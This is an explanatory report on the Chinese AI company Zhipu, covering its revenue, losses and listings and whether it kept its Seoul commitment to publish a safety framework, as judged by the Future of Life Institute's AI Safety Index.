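| 2022 | 57.4 | 84.4 | 1.5 | 143.7 |
| 2023 | 124.5 | 528.9 | 4.2 | 788.0 |
| 2024 | 312.4 | 2,195.4 | 7.0 | 2,958.0 |
| First half of 2024 | 44.9 | 859.2 | 19.1 | 1,235.6 |
| First half of 2025 | 190.9 | 1,594.7 | 8.4 | 2,357.9 |

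For each yuan that customers paid in the first half of 2025, Zhipu spent 0.50 yuan providing the service, 1.09 on sales and marketing, 0.97 on administration and 8.35 on research.

Zhipu's ratio of research spending to revenue fell from 19.1 in the first half of 2024 to 8.4 in the first half of 2025. The ratio for all of 2024 was lower, at 7.0, but Zhipu makes most of its sales late in the year, so the two first halves are the fairer comparison. In 2024 only 14% of its revenue came in the first half, while research spending was spread more evenly. Despite the lower ratio, the net loss nearly doubled between the two first halves.

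These losses include some non-cash costs. Early investors had the right to demand their money back in certain circumstances, so Zhipu recorded their investments as a growing debt. Excluding the growth in that debt and the cost of paying staff in shares, the loss for the first half of 2025 was 1.75 billion yuan.

Installing models on customers' machines earned Zhipu a gross margin of 59%, before research and overheads. Its cloud service roughly broke even on the same measure, down from a margin of 76% in 2022. At mid-2025 prices and costs, each new cloud customer would have contributed almost nothing towards research, so Zhipu needed to do more than attract cloud users.

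From 2022 to mid-2025 Zhipu took in 685 million yuan from customers, less than a tenth of what it had raised from investors. Even so, Frost & Sullivan, a consultancy Zhipu hired for its listing, ranked it second by revenue among Chinese developers of general-purpose models in 2024, with 6.6% of the market. Its sales were low partly because that market was still small.

Zhipu expected about HK$4.17 billion from the offering after costs. uSMART, a Hong Kong brokerage, reported that Zhipu planned to spend 70% of this on model research. It planned to split the rest equally among its model platform, business partnerships and investments, and general expenses.

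Zhipu used up 327 million yuan a month in the first half of 2025. At that rate, the expected proceeds from its listing, worth about 3.79 billion yuan, would last less than a year. Zhipu was in no immediate danger, since it already had 8.94 billion yuan in cash, short-term investments and bank credit in October 2025, enough for another 27 months. But its costs would probably rise if it kept training larger models.

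### The 2025 results and the Shanghai plan

Zhipu's revenue in 2025 was 724.3 million yuan, according to the investment data site Simply Wall St. That was 2.3 times its 2024 revenue, but less than analysts had expected. Nearly three-quarters of the 2025 revenue came in the second half of the year. Zhipu lost 12.03 yuan a share, which implies a total loss of 4.4 to 4.8 billion yuan.

Zhipu's balance sheet improved sharply after the listing. According to etnet's figures, the company owed 8.1 billion yuan more than it owned at the end of 2025 and had net assets of 4.4 billion yuan by June 2026. New money from the share sale accounts for about a third of this change. Most of the rest is due to accounting treatment. Early investors lost their right to demand repayment when Zhipu listed, so their investments stopped counting as debt.

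On 2 June 2026, Zhipu said it intended to apply for a second listing, on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies, according to RTHK's *Zhipu joins Shanghai listing race as AI appetite booms* (2026). Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) reported that the company hoped to raise 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion). That is nearly twice what it raised in all its private rounds.

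In July 2026 Zhipu announced a further sale of shares in Hong Kong. According to a notice from Knowledge Atlas Technology, this sale was open to large American institutions, whereas Zhipu had excluded American investors from its first offering six months earlier.

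## Did Zhipu publish the safety framework it promised?

Zhipu appears not to have published a safety framework by July 2026. When it signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, it promised to publish one by February 2025. In a safety framework, a developer tells the public which severe risks it tests its models for, what level of risk it considers intolerable, and what it does when a model gets close to that level.

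The main evidence is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the July 2026 edition of a twice-yearly report that grades AI companies on safety. It lists Zhipu under "No Public Safety Framework", and Zhipu said the same in its survey response for that edition. But in two surveys in 2025, Zhipu said it had already published its framework.

### What the Seoul commitments required

Sixteen companies signed the commitments at the Seoul summit, and others joined later. The UK government last added signatories to its page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, days before the next summit, in Paris. The commitments are voluntary, so nobody can fine a company for breaking them.

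Each signatory agreed to:

- assess the severe risks of its most advanced models
- set thresholds at which such a risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds
- refrain from developing or deploying a model at all if it could not do so
- publish a framework covering these points before the Paris summit

The commitments let each company choose its own thresholds. A company could define them by what a model can do, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, or how people would use the model.

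OpenAI's safety framework counts harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and OpenAI tests its models against them. When an internal safety group concluded that a version of GPT-5 had reached High, the framework required adequate safeguards before release. Outsiders can read these rules and argue that OpenAI set the levels in the wrong place or applied them badly, but they cannot do this for Zhipu.

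Signatories could leave commercially sensitive details out of their frameworks and share those details only with governments or other trusted parties. So Zhipu could have kept its promise with a fairly short document that revealed little to competitors.

### What Zhipu told the Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For each edition of the Index, it sends companies a survey of about 35 questions, most of them multiple choice, and publishes the answers. Zhipu has answered the last three surveys. It deserves some credit, since the other Chinese companies in the Index, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, answered neither of the last two.

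Several of Zhipu's answers changed from one survey to the next:

| Question | Mid-2025 | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the safety framework | Published, implementation in progress | Published, implementation in progress | None published yet |
| Plan for keeping AGI safe and controllable | Yes, internal | No, but working on it | Yes, internal |
| Technical safety staff | Confidential | 20 to 30 | More than 10 |
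| Emergency measures in place, out of five | 4 | 5 | 5 |

When the Future of Life Institute asked companies about their safety frameworks in mid-2025, Zhipu chose the option for a published framework that it was still implementing, although another option clearly covered companies that had not yet published one. The Index published that July nevertheless urged Zhipu to publish a framework.

Zhipu gave the same answer in the autumn, and this time the Index contradicted itself. The main report, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, stated that Zhipu had no published framework, but the Institute's table on the Seoul commitments listed the framework as published, in almost the same words as Zhipu's survey answer. The Institute probably copied the entry from the survey. It cited company surveys for its statements about Anthropic and xAI but gave no source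 for Zhipu's entry, so anyone who read only the table would have thought Zhipu had kept its promise.

In 2026, Zhipu chose the option "No official Safety Framework published (yet)", which suggests that it had not published a framework in 2025 and later withdrawn it.

A more likely explanation is that Zhipu had an internal document in mind. In both 2025 surveys it said it had a formal written policy of telling regulators when a model exceeded its "unacceptable-risk" threshold, and it could hardly follow that policy without having defined the threshold. Zhipu may also have been thinking of a set of Chinese industry commitments it had signed, or whoever filled in the survey may have made a mistake. Whatever the reason, the 2025 answers were wrong about whether the public could read the framework.

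### How the Index grades companies

The Index's staff collect evidence from company documents, research papers, safety benchmarks, news reports and the survey answers. The 2026 edition sorts this evidence into 37 indicators in six areas. A panel of seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, then gives each company a letter grade in each area, though not every expert grades every area. The experts decide how much weight to give each indicator, and they grade against fixed standards, not on a curve. The Index averages their grades for each area, then averages the six areas to get an overall score, on a scale where an F is worth 0 and an A is worth 4.

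Zhipu's overall grade was D in the first edition, in December 2024, then F in July 2025. The two latest editions break down as follows:

| Area | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | F |
| Current harms | D | C- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | F |
| Information sharing | C- | D |
| Overall | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |

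Zhipu's grade for safety frameworks did not change when the company stopped claiming to have published a framework. In both editions, the experts gave it slightly more than an F, partly because it had a dedicated safety team. Its overall score fell because it received lower grades for risk assessment, governance and information sharing.

The fall was small, and the editions are not perfectly comparable because the 2026 edition has two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and a slightly different panel. Zhipu came fifth in both editions, and Anthropic, the highest scorer, got only a C+.

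The Index can also underrate companies that take precautions without describing them, because they look much the same as companies that take none. It can overrate companies that make false claims, since the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. Zhipu's answers about its framework show why that assumption is a problem.

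### Is the Index unfair to Chinese companies?

The July 2025 edition warned that it rewarded companies for governing themselves and sharing information publicly, which is less customary in China. Chinese companies must also follow binding rules, so they have less reason to write their own. Zhipu's F that July may have partly reflected a difference in business culture.

For the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese laws, standards and policy documents in each area, so that they could judge Chinese companies in context. The experts praised some practices that Chinese rules require, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. Zhipu's grade rose to a D, but the company had also disclosed more by then, so the new method may not fully explain the rise.

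By July 2026 the adjustment seemed to be helping Zhipu. The Future of Life Institute wrote that the company's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership".

The cultural objection is reasonable when applied to the overall grade, but much weaker when applied to the missing framework, because Zhipu chose to sign the Seoul commitments and accepted their deadline. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also published no framework, but they did not break a promise because they had not signed.

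### What Zhipu did disclose

Nearly everything the public knows about Zhipu's internal safety work comes from the company itself.

Zhipu refused to describe its safety staff in mid-2025. That autumn it reported 20 to 30 technical staff across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams, but would not say what they worked on. In 2026 it reported a "Safety Center" with more than ten staff. This is not necessarily a cut, because the earlier figure seems to include people who test and train models for general performance, and "more than ten" could mean 25. Zhipu said the centre protects current products, for example by preventing jailbreaks and filtering harmful content, but mentioned no research on the risks of future models.

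**Outside testing.** In the autumn 2025 survey, companies were asked whether independent organisations had tested their best model for dangerous capabilities before release. Zhipu named the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, and listed the subject as "General Safety Issues". OpenAI named separate testers for biology, hacking and deceptive behaviour. Zhipu did not say whether CAICT tested for any of these.

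The Future of Life Institute praised Zhipu as the only company that let outside testers publish their results without censorship. The value of this policy depends on whether the testers publish anything.

In 2026 Zhipu answered that it had commissioned no independent testing of its latest model before release. CAICT may have tested the previous model but not this one. Zhipu may also have read the question more strictly, since the new survey asked companies to describe their financial and other ties to each tester.

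Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute in mid-2025 that it had done "comprehensive" tests in which it trained a model to excel at dangerous tasks in areas including biology, chemistry, hacking and persuasion. Such tests are especially useful for an open-weight model, which any user can retrain. OpenAI and xAI both said they had not done them on their flagship models. But Zhipu's report on GLM-4.5, published soon afterwards, includes no results from such tests. Without results, outsiders cannot tell how thorough the tests were or whether Zhipu found anything worrying.

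In mid-2025 Zhipu said that in an emergency it could roll a model back to an earlier version within 12 hours and quickly restrict what it could do. It also reported a written emergency plan and a 24-hour line to government agencies. By the autumn it had added a live emergency drill. These measures make sense for Zhipu's own online service but do little about downloaded copies of its models.

### Zhipu on extreme risks

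All three surveys asked Zhipu whether it had a plan to keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) controllable, safe and beneficial. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

In mid-2025 Zhipu said it had an internal plan but preferred not to release it because its models had not reached AGI. That autumn it said it had no plan but was working on one. In 2026 it again said it had an internal plan, which it had not published because the field was developing rapidly and many uncertainties remained.

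It seems unlikely that Zhipu had a plan, lost it and regained it within about a year. Different employees may have filled in the surveys, or the company may have decided that its first plan was too thin to count. I put little weight on either "yes" without a document. Zhipu's original reason for secrecy was also odd, because people need to see a plan for AGI before AGI arrives to criticise and improve it in time.

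Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, took a much clearer public position in October 2025, when he signed a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported it. According to the institute, no leader of the other eight companies in the 2026 Index signed. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did.

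The signature is public, so people can verify it without relying on Zhipu. Signing was also somewhat risky for the head of a company about to ask investors for money. But the statement calls for a general ban and does not commit Zhipu to stopping on its own. The Index found that the company's official communications did not discuss extreme risks, although Zhang and the chief scientist, Tang Jie, had both spoken of the need to prepare for them.

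The experts gave Zhipu an F for existential safety both before and after they could consider the practical effects of the signature. They criticised the company for deferring entirely to government guidance, which they called "complete passivity".

### How other signatories did

The July 2026 Index covers seven companies that signed the Seoul commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published safety frameworks, but Zhipu and the French company Mistral had not.

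METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks in 2025, and Zhipu was not among them. The twelve included companies from outside the United States and Britain, such as Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

Publishing a framework does not guarantee that a company will behave well. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Most of the frameworks also lack numerical thresholds, and xAI has not specified in its framework who has the authority to stop a release.

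Even so, because Anthropic had published its framework, the experts could compare the old and new versions and object to these retreats. If Zhipu has an internal framework, the company could weaken it without outsiders noticing.

### Could Chinese rules or commitments take its place?

In December 2024 Chinese companies including Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba signed a separate set of AI safety commitments, which CAICT published. These partly overlap with the Seoul commitments. The companies agreed to define "realistic" baselines for safety risks, test their models, prepare for security incidents, and assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". They also agreed to tell the public about their models' limitations and their own safety measures.

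The risk baseline in the Chinese commitments is the closest match to a Seoul threshold, but the commitments do not ask a company to publish its baseline in a framework or to withhold a model that crosses it. The Index therefore treats the commitments as background, and one of its experts called them "generic". Zhipu would also still have to show how it does what it promised by signing them.

China's binding rules are stricter about other problems, such as unlawful content. Rules that took effect in 2023 require providers of generative AI services to promptly remove unlawful content, adjust their models where necessary and report the matter to the authorities. Separate rules on synthetic media require providers to keep records and report harmful material. The Future of Life Institute notes that the reporting duty for generative AI concerns information and does not directly address catastrophic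 risks.

Other Chinese documents do address those risks. A voluntary national standard on risk management covers the misuse of AI to develop biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control. A government policy framework says developers should prevent any loss of control that could threaten humanity's survival. Neither is legally binding. Local rules in Shanghai and Shenzhen require safety assessments of high-risk systems before use, but do not apply directly to Zhipu.

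Chinese officials may still know more about Zhipu's precautions than the public does. They can question the company privately, and Zhipu says it would tell them if a model crossed its threshold. Such private disclosure could reduce the risk, but it would not fulfil Zhipu's promise to publish a safety framework.

In August 2026, Zhipu delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for a safety evaluation. If it still had no public framework at that point, outsiders could not have known what result would have led it to withhold the weights permanently.
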